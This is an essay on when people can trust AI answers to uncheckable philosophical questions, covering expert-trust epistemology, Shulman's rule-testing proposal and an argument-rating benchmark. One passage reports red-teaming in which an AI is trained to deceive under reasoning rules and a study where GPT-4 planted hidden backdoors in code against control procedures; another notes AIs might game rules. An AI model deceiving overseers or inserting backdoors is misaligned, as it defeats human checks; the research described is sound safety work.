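# Trusting AI answers to philosophical questions that cannot be checked

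## What it takes to trust an answer nobody can check

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasons for belief, have long asked when a person who cannot judge a question herself may rely on someone else's answer. The problem takes a new form with AI chatbots, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing and answer questions on any subject, including moral and philosophical ones. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI advisers could in time help people with even the most abstract of these questions. People would then need some way to tell good philosophical advice from bad. They can judge a mechanic or a weather forecaster by waiting to see what happens, but that doesn't work for much of philosophy.

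### Questions with no answer key

A question is uncheckable when no observation, proof or agreed procedure settles whether an answer to it is right. A single philosophical topic can include both checkable and uncheckable questions. In population ethics, for example, the total view holds that one outcome is better than another whenever it contains a greater sum of welfare. We can check what this implies with arithmetic. A billion people at welfare level 80 have a total of 80 billion, and ten billion people at level 10 have a total of 100 billion, so the total view ranks the second population higher. But no measurement bears on whether the view is true, and nobody has a proof from premises that all sides accept. Philosophers argue from their intuitions about cases, and they disagree about those intuitions.

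A user asks an AI adviser whether a larger population with lower welfare can be better than a smaller, happier one. The adviser answers yes.

The question comes from a well-known paradox on which philosophers remain split. The adviser has given an unconditional yes, rather than "yes, if the total view is true", which the user could confirm on paper.

People can be right to believe an answer that nobody can check. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives some examples. Stars that have receded beyond the visible universe still exist. No leprechaun appeared in the author's bedroom two minutes ago, made a cup of soup and vanished. Nobody can verify either claim, but doubting them would be odd. These are easy cases, though. Astronomers have tested the physics behind the claim about stars on the ones they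 can see, and nobody has any reason to think that a star stops existing when it leaves our view. The population question has no comparable body of tested theory behind it. Bentham's Bulldog, who is optimistic on the whole, puts the chance at "maybe 60%" that the world could, even in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

### Four proposed grounds for trust

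Warrant is good reason to believe an answer. A proxy is something a person can check and treats as a sign that an uncheckable answer is right. Transfer is the step from success on a proxy to warrant for the uncheckable answer. If the user believes what the adviser says about populations because it forecasts elections well, its forecasting score is the proxy, and the transfer is the step from that score to warrant for its ethical answer.

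People have suggested four proxies for checking an answer directly. The first is a good record on questions with known answers. The second is legible reasoning, written out so that a reader can follow and test each step. The third is agreement among several separately trained models. The fourth is endorsement, a person's judgement, after time or reflection, that the advice was right.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman relies mostly on track record. Developers would have AIs follow different explicit rules for reasoning, see which rules do best on questions with knowable answers, and then apply those rules to harder topics. He also gave a reason to care about agreement. Religions have many incompatible creation stories, while scientists of every religion arrive at the same account of dinosaurs and plate tectonics, and someone who understands none of the geology can still learn something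 from that agreement. He came closest to appealing to endorsement when he said that, as people got better at assessing claims, "we've liked how society has adjusted its values". Bentham's Bulldog takes up both track record and agreement, and adds a version of legible reasoning in which philosophers grade an AI on how well it argues and ignore, as far as they can, whether they share its conclusion.

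Warrant requires less than knowledge. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) holds that a person knows something only if she formed the belief in a way that could not easily have led her wrong. Someone who considers the odds and concludes that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, because a few balls falling differently would have made her belief false. Pritchard grants that chatbots are accurate most of the time, and argues that their answers are fragile in a similar way, since the same systems also fabricate facts and sources. On his account, a person whose only basis for a belief is a chatbot's output therefore lacks knowledge, though she can gain it by checking the output and finding independent support. Such support is mostly unavailable on the population question, so the realistic aim is to have as much confidence in the adviser's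 "yes" as the evidence justifies, as the lottery player does in her belief that she lost.

### What a passed check is worth

Probability theory has a standard way to say how much a test result should move someone's confidence. The likelihood ratio of a pass is how probable a pass is if the answer is right, divided by how probable a pass is if the answer is wrong:

likelihood ratio = P(pass, if the answer is right) ÷ P(pass, if the answer is wrong)

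Confidence then changes by a simple rule, in which "odds" means the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the user starts at 50%, so her odds are 1. The adviser passes a check that advisers with the right answer pass 90% of the time and advisers with the wrong answer pass 75% of the time. This multiplies her odds by 90 ÷ 75 = 1.2, which gives a probability of 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55%. The gain is small, even though advisers with the right answer nearly always pass, because advisers with the wrong answer usually pass too.

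If 99% of right advisers pass a check but so do 99% of wrong ones, the ratio is 1 and her confidence stays at 50%. A check that only 30% of right advisers pass, but just 3% of wrong ones, has a ratio of 10, and a pass would raise her confidence to about 91%. She can learn very little from the pass rate of right advisers without comparing it with the pass rate of wrong ones.

Two people can agree entirely about a check and still disagree about the answer if they started with different levels of confidence. A sceptic who begins at 10% and accepts the same ratio of 1.2 ends at about 12%. An easy check can also be more useful when the adviser fails it than when the adviser passes. With the 90% and 75% figures, a failure has a ratio of 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4, which takes the user from 50% down to about 29%.

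The percentages are hard to obtain. Researchers can measure a medical test's accuracy by trying it on patients whose condition they already know. Nobody has a set of answers to the population question that are known to be right or wrong, so nobody can count how often each kind passes. Any figure has to come from other questions, and it may not carry over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a perfect score on answerable questions proves that the adviser reasons well on those. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that the skill carries over to population ethics, that an adviser whose skill carries over is right there 90% of the time, and that any other adviser is right half the time. The probability that the "yes" is right is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 60%, which is ten percentage points better than a coin toss. The improvement could be smaller, because an adviser whose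 skill doesn't carry over might be wrong more often than right.

### How laypeople choose between experts

The problem is older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The standard modern treatment is Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which imagines a novice facing two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of his own in the field, or none he trusts enough to use, and he can't become an expert before he has to decide. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, describes two broad solutions, which are to assess the issue yourself or to assess how reliable the speakers are. Goldman and those who followed him mostly choose the second, because the novice is badly placed to assess the issue.

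He lists five sources of evidence the novice might use. Four of them are fairly similar to grounds for trusting an AI adviser.

| Source of evidence about a human expert | Nearest ground for trusting an AI adviser | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' | Legible reasoning | The novice often cannot judge the premises, or how well they support the conclusion |
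| Agreement from other experts | Agreement between separately trained models | It adds nothing if the others merely follow the first |
| Appraisals by "meta-experts", credentials included | Endorsement, loosely | It rests on the appraisers' agreeing with the expert about the basics |
| Evidence of interests and biases | None of the four | Outsiders struggle to see a bias that a whole field shares |
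| Past track record | Record on answerable questions | The novice must be able to see which past answers were right |

Goldman distinguishes two ways a listener can use experts' arguments. She may see for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion, which gives her direct justification. Or she may notice that one expert keeps rebutting the other's evidence without being rebutted in return, and infer that this expert probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect inference delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, thinks the problem is worse with AI. People who write like physicists tend to know some physics, since they usually learn the two together. Chatbots learn the style directly from text, so a reader can't use it as a clue to how much physics they know.

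Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show when a second expert's agreement adds evidence. If a guru's disciples believe whatever he believes, then once a novice knows the guru's view, a disciple's agreement is certain whether the view is true or false. The ratio is therefore 1, and even a thousand disciples add no evidence. The same is true of less obedient followers. A follower might agree with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, but the ratio is still 1 if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. The novice needs some reason to think that the second expert would have caught the first one's mistake.

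None of the four grounds covers the table's row on interests and biases, although these are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out about. Friedberg and colleagues (1999), whom Goldman cites, compared published reports on new cancer drugs and found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. In Shulman's example from the 80,000 Hours interview, a user asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate its maker, OpenAI, and gets a proposal very favourable to the company. The commercial motive is harder to see on questions about populations, but a slant from training would do the same damage.

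Endorsement fits the table least well. A person who looks back and approves of the advice resembles an appraiser, but she also resembles someone compiling a track record, using her own later opinion in place of the usual facts.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record is possibly the novice's best source of evidence. When an astronomer predicts a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, ordinary people cannot judge the claim, but anyone there can look up on the day and check. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown that she has some way of knowing that others lack. The method depends on laypeople eventually being able to judge the expert's claims. That never happens with the population question, so any track record the adviser has must come from other questions.

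That needn't be fatal, because evidence of expertise in one field can justify some trust in another. Nguyen points out in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that a layperson can't evaluate particle physics but can see that nuclear reactors work. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physicists, so working reactors are some reason to trust the physicists too. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island when outsiders can't test for expertise in it and it isn't connected to a field where they can. Nguyen's likeliest candidates are morality and aesthetics, with philosophy as a possible third. A working reactor is no evidence of expertise in population ethics, for example, because engineers don't rely on it. Shulman's proposal is in effect an attempt to connect such fields to ones that outsiders can check, through rules of reasoning that both share.

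Magnus doubts that a chatbot's good answers to some questions show that it can be trusted on closely related ones. People often test a source on the part of a topic they know and then trust it on the rest, which works because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out just where theirs did. When Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5 about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, its answers were sometimes pretty good. Its answers about a little-known but closely related thesis were often terrible. That model dates from 2022 and 2023 and current ones are far stronger, so the example is poor evidence of how often this kind of test fails today. But it does show that a chatbot can answer well on a familiar topic and badly on an obscure one closely related to it, which a human expert would seldom do.

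### Two questions for every check

When the user checks the adviser's "yes", she has to ask how well a wrong adviser would score on the same check. She also has to ask whether good scores still go with right answers on questions nobody can check.

Polished prose is little evidence that an adviser is right, because an adviser with the wrong view in population ethics writes just as well as one with the right view, so the ratio is close to 1. Long division is a better test in that it separates careful systems from careless ones, but nobody has a reason to think that good dividers are right about ethics. The serious proposals lie between these two. Forecasting, for example, takes an ability to weigh evidence and an ability to resist wishful thinking, and it would be surprising if neither helped in moral philosophy. It is much less clear how much they help when the dispute is over which intuitions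 to start from.

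## Choosing answerable questions to test the adviser on

A newspaper can mislead its readers without printing anything false, for example by reporting every offence that members of one group commit and hardly any that other people commit. A researcher can test whether an article is misleading, even though that sounds like a matter of opinion. The researcher asks readers about things with known answers, such as the government's figures for wheat production in Iowa, and finds out whether the article left them with false beliefs. Shulman uses this example in the 80,000 Hours interview to show how people can partly test a question whose answer they can't check directly. His plan for philosophy extends this idea to rules of reasoning.

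### Shulman's proposal

The plan builds on constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic. Developers write rules in ordinary language, such as an instruction to prefer the less offensive of two responses, and an AI model takes over judging which response fits the rule better. Shulman would write explicit rules for how to reason (epistemic rules). These could include basic logic (from "if A then B" and "A", infer B), asking whether one would reach the same conclusion if the political parties in a dispute swapped places, and stating a hypothesis before looking at the data.

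Rules like the last one have already been tried in human science. Shulman says that around half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate. Under Registered Reports, a journal accepts or rejects a study based on its plan, before there are any results, and he says these studies replicate about as well as they claim to. Researchers who volunteer for the scheme may be more careful than average, so the rule might not explain all of the improvement. Still, it is a good example of what he wants, a practice that people can adopt deliberately and whose effect on accuracy they can measure.

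Shulman wants the set of rules that performs best on questions with knowable answers to be as small and simple as possible. His extreme case is a rule a million gigabytes long that lists what to say in every situation. An AI following it would score perfectly on the listed questions, but nobody would learn anything about how it would do on others.

Trying many sets of rules also makes it more likely that a worthless set will do well by luck. Suppose that 1,000 sets are all worthless and that an AI following any of them guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions. Each set has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, so there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets it. There are far fewer short sets of rules than long ones, so a developer who sticks to short ones has fewer chances to find one that does well by luck.

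The next step is to train an AI to deceive people while obeying all the rules. Whenever it gets a false conclusion through, the developers have found a gap to close. Shulman cited a new preprint from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose researchers had GPT-4 write programs containing hidden backdoors and then tried out procedures for getting good code from it without letting a backdoor through. The procedures helped, though they weren't perfect. He hopes for rules so robust that an honest AI can make its case under them and a dishonest one can't. But developers can only count a successful deception if they know that the conclusion was false, so this step also has to happen on checkable topics. (Whether an AI might learn to game the rules during training is a further problem.)

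Before asking the AI philosophical questions, Shulman would test the winning rules on forecasts that are hard in the way philosophy is, because the evidence is suggestive but not decisive. One test would be whether an AI that followed the rules, given only the data of 1900, would have anticipated quantum mechanics. Physicists already had some evidence, in measurements of the light from hot objects that their theories couldn't explain, but not much. Shulman thinks the AI's answers to the philosophical questions would be better than those we reach now, "probably quite dramatically so". He says the plan depends on having solved the other problems in getting AIs to follow the rules they are given.

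### A contest between ways of reasoning

Bentham's Bulldog proposes making this a competition. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with its own epistemic rules. The AIs could differ in how much weight they give intuitions, whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, how they trade simplicity against fit with the data, and how they extend lessons from observable matters to unobservable ones. The developers would see which AI does best in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then ask that AI about philosophy.

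Suppose two of the contestants disagree about the user's population question. The first puts simple principles ahead of intuitions about cases, so it adopts the total view and answers yes. The second won't accept a principle that clashes with a strong intuition about a case. It rejects the total view because that view can favour a vast population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one with wonderful lives, and it answers no. If the first contestant won the competition easily, should the user believe its "yes"?

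How far to trust the winning AI on philosophical questions depends on why it won. Physicists have good reason to prefer simple theories, because these tend to predict new data better than complicated ones do. Population ethics has no new data to predict, so it's not clear that the preference is useful there. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this problem and concedes that good reasoning in verifiable fields may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data. Mathematics and forecasting also hardly ever require a choice between a principle and a moral intuition, so an AI that favors principles and one that favors intuitions could earn the same score and still give the user opposite answers to philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests mixing the views of the best performers, which would protect against the quirks of any one set of rules but wouldn't help much if the mix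 contained both of these AIs.

### Where the test questions could come from

A test should work better if its questions resemble the one the user cares about. A neighbouring question is an answerable question that resembles an uncheckable one closely enough to test the adviser in its place. Disputes that people have since settled are an obvious source. Shulman's examples are the divine right of kings and the exclusion of women from professions.

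Any current chatbot, if asked about the divine right of kings, will reject it, because it learned from text people wrote after the doctrine collapsed. An adviser with terrible views on population ethics would pass this test as easily as one with excellent views, so passing is almost no evidence of which kind it is. A better test would train an AI only on text from before the dispute ended and check whether its rules lead it to the answer that later won. This is feasible in principle, although there is much less text from earlier centuries.

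Even then, the value of the test depends on how the old disputes were settled. Shulman points out that moral claims often came bundled with factual ones. Opponents of admitting women to a profession argued that it would be bad because women didn't want to enter it, but if that had been true, nobody would have needed a ban. An AI that rejected this argument in 1850 would have shown that it could spot a bad inference and a false claim about the world. These skills are useful, but they may not help much with the total view, because people who disagree about it mostly agree about the facts and the arithmetic.

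The settled questions may also be unrepresentative. According to a New Humanist review of one of his books, the philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy seems to make no progress partly because the parts that develop become separate fields, as biology and psychology did. If he is right, the old philosophical questions that now have agreed answers are largely the ones people found a way to check. The population question would be different, because we have no way to check answers to it, which is why we need the test.

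Test questions can also come from philosophy itself, in cases where people are confident despite having no way to check. Bentham's Bulldog accepted this addition in the comments under his Forethought post. The post suggests some candidates, including that logical positivism is false and that average utilitarianism isn't the right moral view. Logical positivists held that a statement has meaning only if logic or observation can verify it. A standard objection is that neither can verify that principle, so the case against logical positivism comes fairly close to a proof.

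Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average welfare, and it is closely related to the user's question. Suppose 100 people have a welfare level of 90. Adding one person with a miserable life at −10 lowers the average to about 89, while adding 100 people with good lives at 80 lowers it to 85. On the average view, adding the one miserable person is therefore better, which nearly everyone finds absurd. An AI that accepted this view would always answer "no" to the user, since a larger population with lower average welfare could never be better. An adviser that rejects the view for good reasons has avoided one mistaken reason for answering "no", which is some evidence for its "yes".

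Philosophers reject the average view largely because of their intuitions about cases like this one, so a tester who includes it rewards AIs that let such intuitions overrule a neat principle. Those AIs will also tend to reject the total view, because it favours vast populations with barely tolerable lives. The test question therefore favours the second contestant over the first before either has addressed the user's question, and somebody who thinks that intuitions about cases are unreliable would have no reason to accept the result.

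People also differ in which answers they are confident about. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erases her memory between wakings. He holds that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one third. He invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example, and some would, because a number of philosophers are just as sure that the answer is one half. If each tester picks the cases, the AI that scores best will tend to be the one that agrees with the tester.

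Forecasts avoid this problem, since nobody has to decide by intuition whether a recession happened. Developers can fairly test a model trained on text up to 2021 by asking it what happened in 2022. Training the model on the results is harder, because correcting one answer can leak information about others. Shulman describes a model that knows only what was known in 2002, which developers correct on whether there was a recession in 2008. The correction also shifts its answers about unemployment and health around 2008, so those answers are no longer real forecasts. Similarly, correcting a model's mistakes about quantum mechanics gives it a hint about nuclear weapons.

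The people who write the AI's epistemic rules can also leak answers, because they know how twentieth-century physics turned out. A rule telling the AI to consider whether apparently continuous quantities come in steps would help it greatly in the 1900 test, and the rule's author might sincerely regard it as general good sense. Shulman's preference for few and simple rules limits this leakage but can't remove it, because even a short rule can reflect a lot of hindsight.

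Independent test cases are also scarce. Shulman notes that developers could get plenty of separate data points by forecasting what will happen to a million workers, or the romantic lives of 100 million people. These plentiful questions are the least like moral philosophy, though, and for large events there is only one history, whose parts are connected. Suppose one set of rules gets 70% of large historical questions right in the long run and another gets 60%. On 20 independent questions, the worse set will do at least as well as the better one about three times in ten. On 200 questions, that falls to about 2%. History probably doesn't contain 200 independent disputes as deep as the one over slavery. The arguments about kings, slaves and women's rights also shared so many authors and religious assumptions that a tester should count them as fewer cases than they appear to be.

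### Is philosophy just another science?

The case for transfer would be stronger if philosophers and scientists worked in much the same way. In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2025–26 centenary series, Williamson distinguishes a narrow sense of "science", which covers fields like physics and biology that use experiments and measuring instruments, from a broad sense, which covers any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. The broad sense includes archival history and mathematics, which may be the most rigorous discipline even though mathematicians seldom run experiments. Williamson thinks it includes philosophy too. Philosophers' evidence includes logical proofs, common-sense knowledge of the world, results from other sciences, and hypothetical cases, which physicists also use in thought experiments.

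*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, considers what Williamson's view of philosophy would imply for AI. On the post's reading, he holds that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If so, AIs that could do the work of natural scientists and mathematicians should be able to do philosophy too. Williamson also sees philosophical progress as the accumulated work of thousands of people, some great and some mediocre. That would suit AI well, since many copies of a model could each work on a small part of a problem.

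This helps the user less than it seems to, because the sciences differ greatly. Williamson recalls telling a philosopher who thought that all knowledge comes from natural science that one should ask a historian, not a physicist, what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg. His point was that history is a source of knowledge, but the example also shows that someone can be superb in one science and a poor guide in another. If population ethics is as far from physics as the history of Gettysburg is, then an AI's results in physics are weak evidence of its reliability on population ethics. The habits that good historians and good physicists share, such as noticing when a favourite theory has stopped fitting the evidence, might carry over.

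Wei Dai, who worked in cryptography before turning to AI safety, doubts that even this much will carry over. In a 2023 comment quoted in the post, he says that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that their methods don't look very similar on the surface. He thinks it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. In a reply to the post, he adds that we have explicit though far from perfect accounts of good method in science and mathematics, and nothing remotely like them in philosophy.

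Dai's account of science is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method for prediction. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each one a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, and predicts by a weighted vote. A program three bits shorter than another gets eight times its weight. No computer could carry out the full method, but it defines exactly how to trade simplicity against fit with the data. For mathematics, Dai points to formal logic and set theory, which define precisely what counts as a proof.

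Philosophy has no account of good reasoning comparable to Solomonoff induction, so it is hard to check whether epistemic rules that work in other fields will also work there. If a set of rules does well at forecasting, a developer can compare it with Solomonoff induction, see roughly why it works, and make an informed guess about where it will stop working. For moral philosophy, the developer has only the rules' scores in other fields. Philosophers may still have good methods, and those methods may resemble scientists' methods. Mathematicians proved theorems for over two thousand years before anyone wrote down the axioms of set theory.

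Dai also asks why, if philosophy is one more science, we understand it so much less well than the others. Williamson's view of progress suggests that this is because fields tend to leave philosophy once they acquire explicit methods, so whatever remains will always look underdeveloped. That may well be true, but population ethics is part of what remains, so we would still lack explicit methods for answering its questions.

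Bentham's Bulldog argues from human evolution that skill at practical problems can transfer to philosophy. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for getting philosophical questions right. This favoured a general ability to reason, which has since led people to some philosophical knowledge. If skill at practical problems transferred in humans, it could transfer in AIs. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that people have philosophical knowledge on difficult questions. A sceptic about population ethics will grant that we know the external world exists but deny that anyone has done more than guess about the total view.

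A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and would learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation. When Dai asked for examples of people who had succeeded this way, the commenter mainly offered his own experience. That is weak evidence that building a company teaches more philosophy, but his claim about abstract reasoning fits the fact that people do best in fields with quick feedback.

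### Good rules and bad starting points

Even if transfer works and the adviser reasons superbly, it could start from the wrong intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog raises this objection himself, noting that careful reflection might only make a thinker's beliefs consistent, and that reaching the right view in ethics may require starting with the right intuitions. For example, one AI might start out convinced that adding happy people makes the world better, and another that it makes no difference. Both could follow the same rules without error and give the user conflicting answers.

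He replies that superintelligent AIs might have better intuitions than ours, since they would presumably lack the usual human biases. People are bad at grasping scale, for instance, because they can't picture large numbers. In the user's question, someone who prefers the small, happy population may fail to feel how much good there is in ten billion decent lives. Someone on the other side can answer that the preference has nothing to do with scale, and that a large total doesn't help people who are each worse off, and a forecasting score won't settle which of them is right.

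Elsewhere in the post, Bentham's Bulldog takes comfort in the thought that AIs will pick up many human intuitions from their training text. Both hopes can come true only if training removes the biases and keeps the insights, and a developer would need to be able to tell the biases from the insights to confirm that it had.

The philosopher Robert Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, raises a similar problem about the method in which philosophers adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. He regards this method as ordinary scientific practice, with intuitions serving as observations. Scientists also dismiss some of their observations as noise, but they can test their instruments. An astronomer who doubts a new telescope can point it at a distant ship, write down what she sees, and check her notes against the ship when it arrives.

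Cummins argued that nobody can calibrate philosophical intuitions like this, because it would require an independent source of the facts the intuitions are about. A well-developed theory of the subject might provide one, but anyone who had such a theory could get the answers from it and would no longer need intuitions. So the user can learn something about the adviser's rules from test scores, but very little about the moral intuitions it applies them to.

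*Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable* replies to an argument that experience doesn't make philosophers' intuitions more trustworthy. It defends the view that philosophers do get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. Much of this feedback presumably comes from colleagues' objections and counterexamples, which can expose a careless or confused intuition. An AI could get a great deal of such feedback very quickly. But most of it consists of other people's intuitions, so it would do little to correct a mistake the whole profession shared.

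Sarah McGrath has raised the same difficulty about people who claim moral expertise. According to Sherman's *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014), she argued in 2008 that there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", on who is getting moral questions right. Her *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) turns our doubts about moral experts into a puzzle for people who believe in objective moral facts. As *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes the puzzle, relying on experts is normal in many areas but suspicious in morality, which is odd if morality is like those areas. That paper's explanation is that relying on someone else's moral judgement is like deferring to an epistemic peer, a person no better placed to judge than oneself. If the user's adviser is a peer in this sense, its "yes"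 is worth about as much as a thoughtful friend's.

Cholbi goes further and argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian, for example, might approve different experts, and each would think the other's test was bad. The average view caused the same problem for the contest between AIs.

McGrath later made a concession that may be the most useful point in this literature for someone testing an adviser. Sherman reports that in a 2011 exchange with the philosopher Nathan King, McGrath accepted that abolitionists had good reason to think themselves better placed than their opponents, because money from the slave trade had probably skewed the opponents' moral judgement. Nobody can directly measure how much financial interest distorts moral views, but Sherman says we have good inductive evidence that it does, because we know it distorts other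 kinds of views. In this case, evidence from checkable fields does carry over to ethics, and it shows which judgements to distrust.

A tester could apply Shulman's rule about swapping the interested parties by asking the adviser the same moral question with the beneficiaries reversed. If its answer changes, the user has a reason to distrust it. An adviser with wrong but impartial views would still pass. McGrath doubts that any current moral controversy has one side that clearly depends on bias, bad arguments or false information. In the dispute over populations, it's hard even to identify the interested parties.

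Another commenter under the Forethought post thinks the discussion relies too heavily on scores. The commenter writes that epistemology is "about more than extrapolating from labeled examples", and that we can also ask whether the rules an AI follows seem plausible in their own right. When Bentham's Bulldog offered to add philosophical cases with confident answers, the commenter replied that this leaves open how we should decide that those answers are right.

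This works well for some rules. A user can see without a track record that an adviser's conclusion shouldn't depend on the order in which it considers the cases, and could reject an adviser that broke this rule even if its forecasts were excellent. The rule that separates the two contestants is harder to judge. Some philosophers find it obvious that a strong intuition about a case should defeat a simple principle, while others find it just as obvious that such intuitions are often prejudice or a failure of imagination. A user who agrees with the first group has a reason to doubt the adviser's "yes", and a perfect score in physics does little to remove that doubt.

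## What tests on answerable philosophy have predicted so far

Contests in physics and forecasting would test the adviser on questions far removed from the user's. Researchers have also built tests from philosophy itself, and it matters what those tests measure. For example, a researcher can ask an AI which of two populations the total view ranks higher and check the answer with arithmetic. She can also ask how much an objection damages the view and compare the AI's rating with an expert's. If she asks whether the view is true, she can only record the AI's position.

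So researchers can find out whether AIs that get more of the provable answers right also judge arguments more like experts do, but not whether those AIs take better positions on questions like the one the adviser answered "yes" to.

### Rating objections

Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion often agree about which arguments bear on it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built a test on this observation in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. For example, some critics object that utilitarianism breaks down when there is an infinite amount of welfare to add up. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both see that this objection is nearly irrelevant to a defense of utilitarianism that covers only finite cases.

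The dataset has 442 short texts that each defend a position, taken from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources, and 951 critiques of them. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. To get difficult ones, the researchers had models write many critiques and kept some on which their best AI judges disagreed. Six people rated the critiques, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated almost all. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the position (centrality), how far it refutes that target (strength), and how good it is overall. The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, so a critique that completely refutes a claim with a centrality of 0.5 starts at 0.5. An appeal to authority, such as "Most philosophers reject this", has a strength of zero.

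One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". That is wrong, because the premise only reports what she believes and could be true even if she were wrong about Bertie. The "ought" comes from the second premise, since if all her beliefs are true, so is her belief that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave it 0.9.

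Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong verdict after little reasoning. Opus 4 wrote that the premise "smuggles in" moral content and called this a well-known fallacy. The complaint is common in philosophy, and it would have been correct about the other premise. The researchers found that putting a few examples in the prompt makes models reason more thoroughly and prevents some of these errors.

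They scored each model by comparing critiques of the same text. If the expert gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.3 and the model ranked them the other way round, the penalty was the gap between the expert's scores, 0.6. If the model rated them equally, the penalty was 0.3. A lower average penalty is better, and random ratings averaged 0.173. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, at 0.080, followed by its o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.146 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.158. The margins of error are around 0.02, so the order of the top few means little, but newer models mostly beat older ones from the same company, and larger ones mostly beat smaller ones. The researchers had worried that training a model to please users, or to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas, might make it a worse judge as it got better at other things.

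The test can be no more reliable than its ratings. Four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The group then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements disappeared, and the group largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. This is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset, although Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have agreed less.

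One disagreement that remained was over a critique of a text arguing that lack of money doesn't make a person less free. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removes people's legs at birth, and claims that the two are equally unfree to walk. Raters' overall scores for the critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because they differed over how compelling the comparison was. Much of population ethics, the field the user's question comes from, consists of arguments that rely on comparisons like this, so experts' ratings are probably least reliable there.

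A model could also score well without following the arguments. The long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the writing styles.

The 2026 version is larger and contains 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a test of consistency and a test of decision theory. Argument ratings make up 60% of the index, and the other two tests make up 20% each. Random guessing scores 0, and the researchers put the realistic maximum at about 91 instead of 100 because even experts don't reproduce each other's ratings exactly. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

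Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the argument part separately, as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. The experts' ratings don't correlate perfectly with each other, so the ceiling for a model is about 0.85. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching it around the middle of 2027. A model that reached it would be about as good as these experts at telling which objections they find strong. If the experts share a mistaken intuition about populations, the best-scoring model would reproduce it.

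### Newcomb's problem

The decision theory test in the index consists of questions with provable answers about variations on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the usual version. A woman can see $1,000 in a transparent box beside an opaque box, and she may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly accurate predictor has already guessed what she will do. If the predictor guessed that she would take only the opaque box, the predictor put $1 million in it. Otherwise the predictor left it empty.

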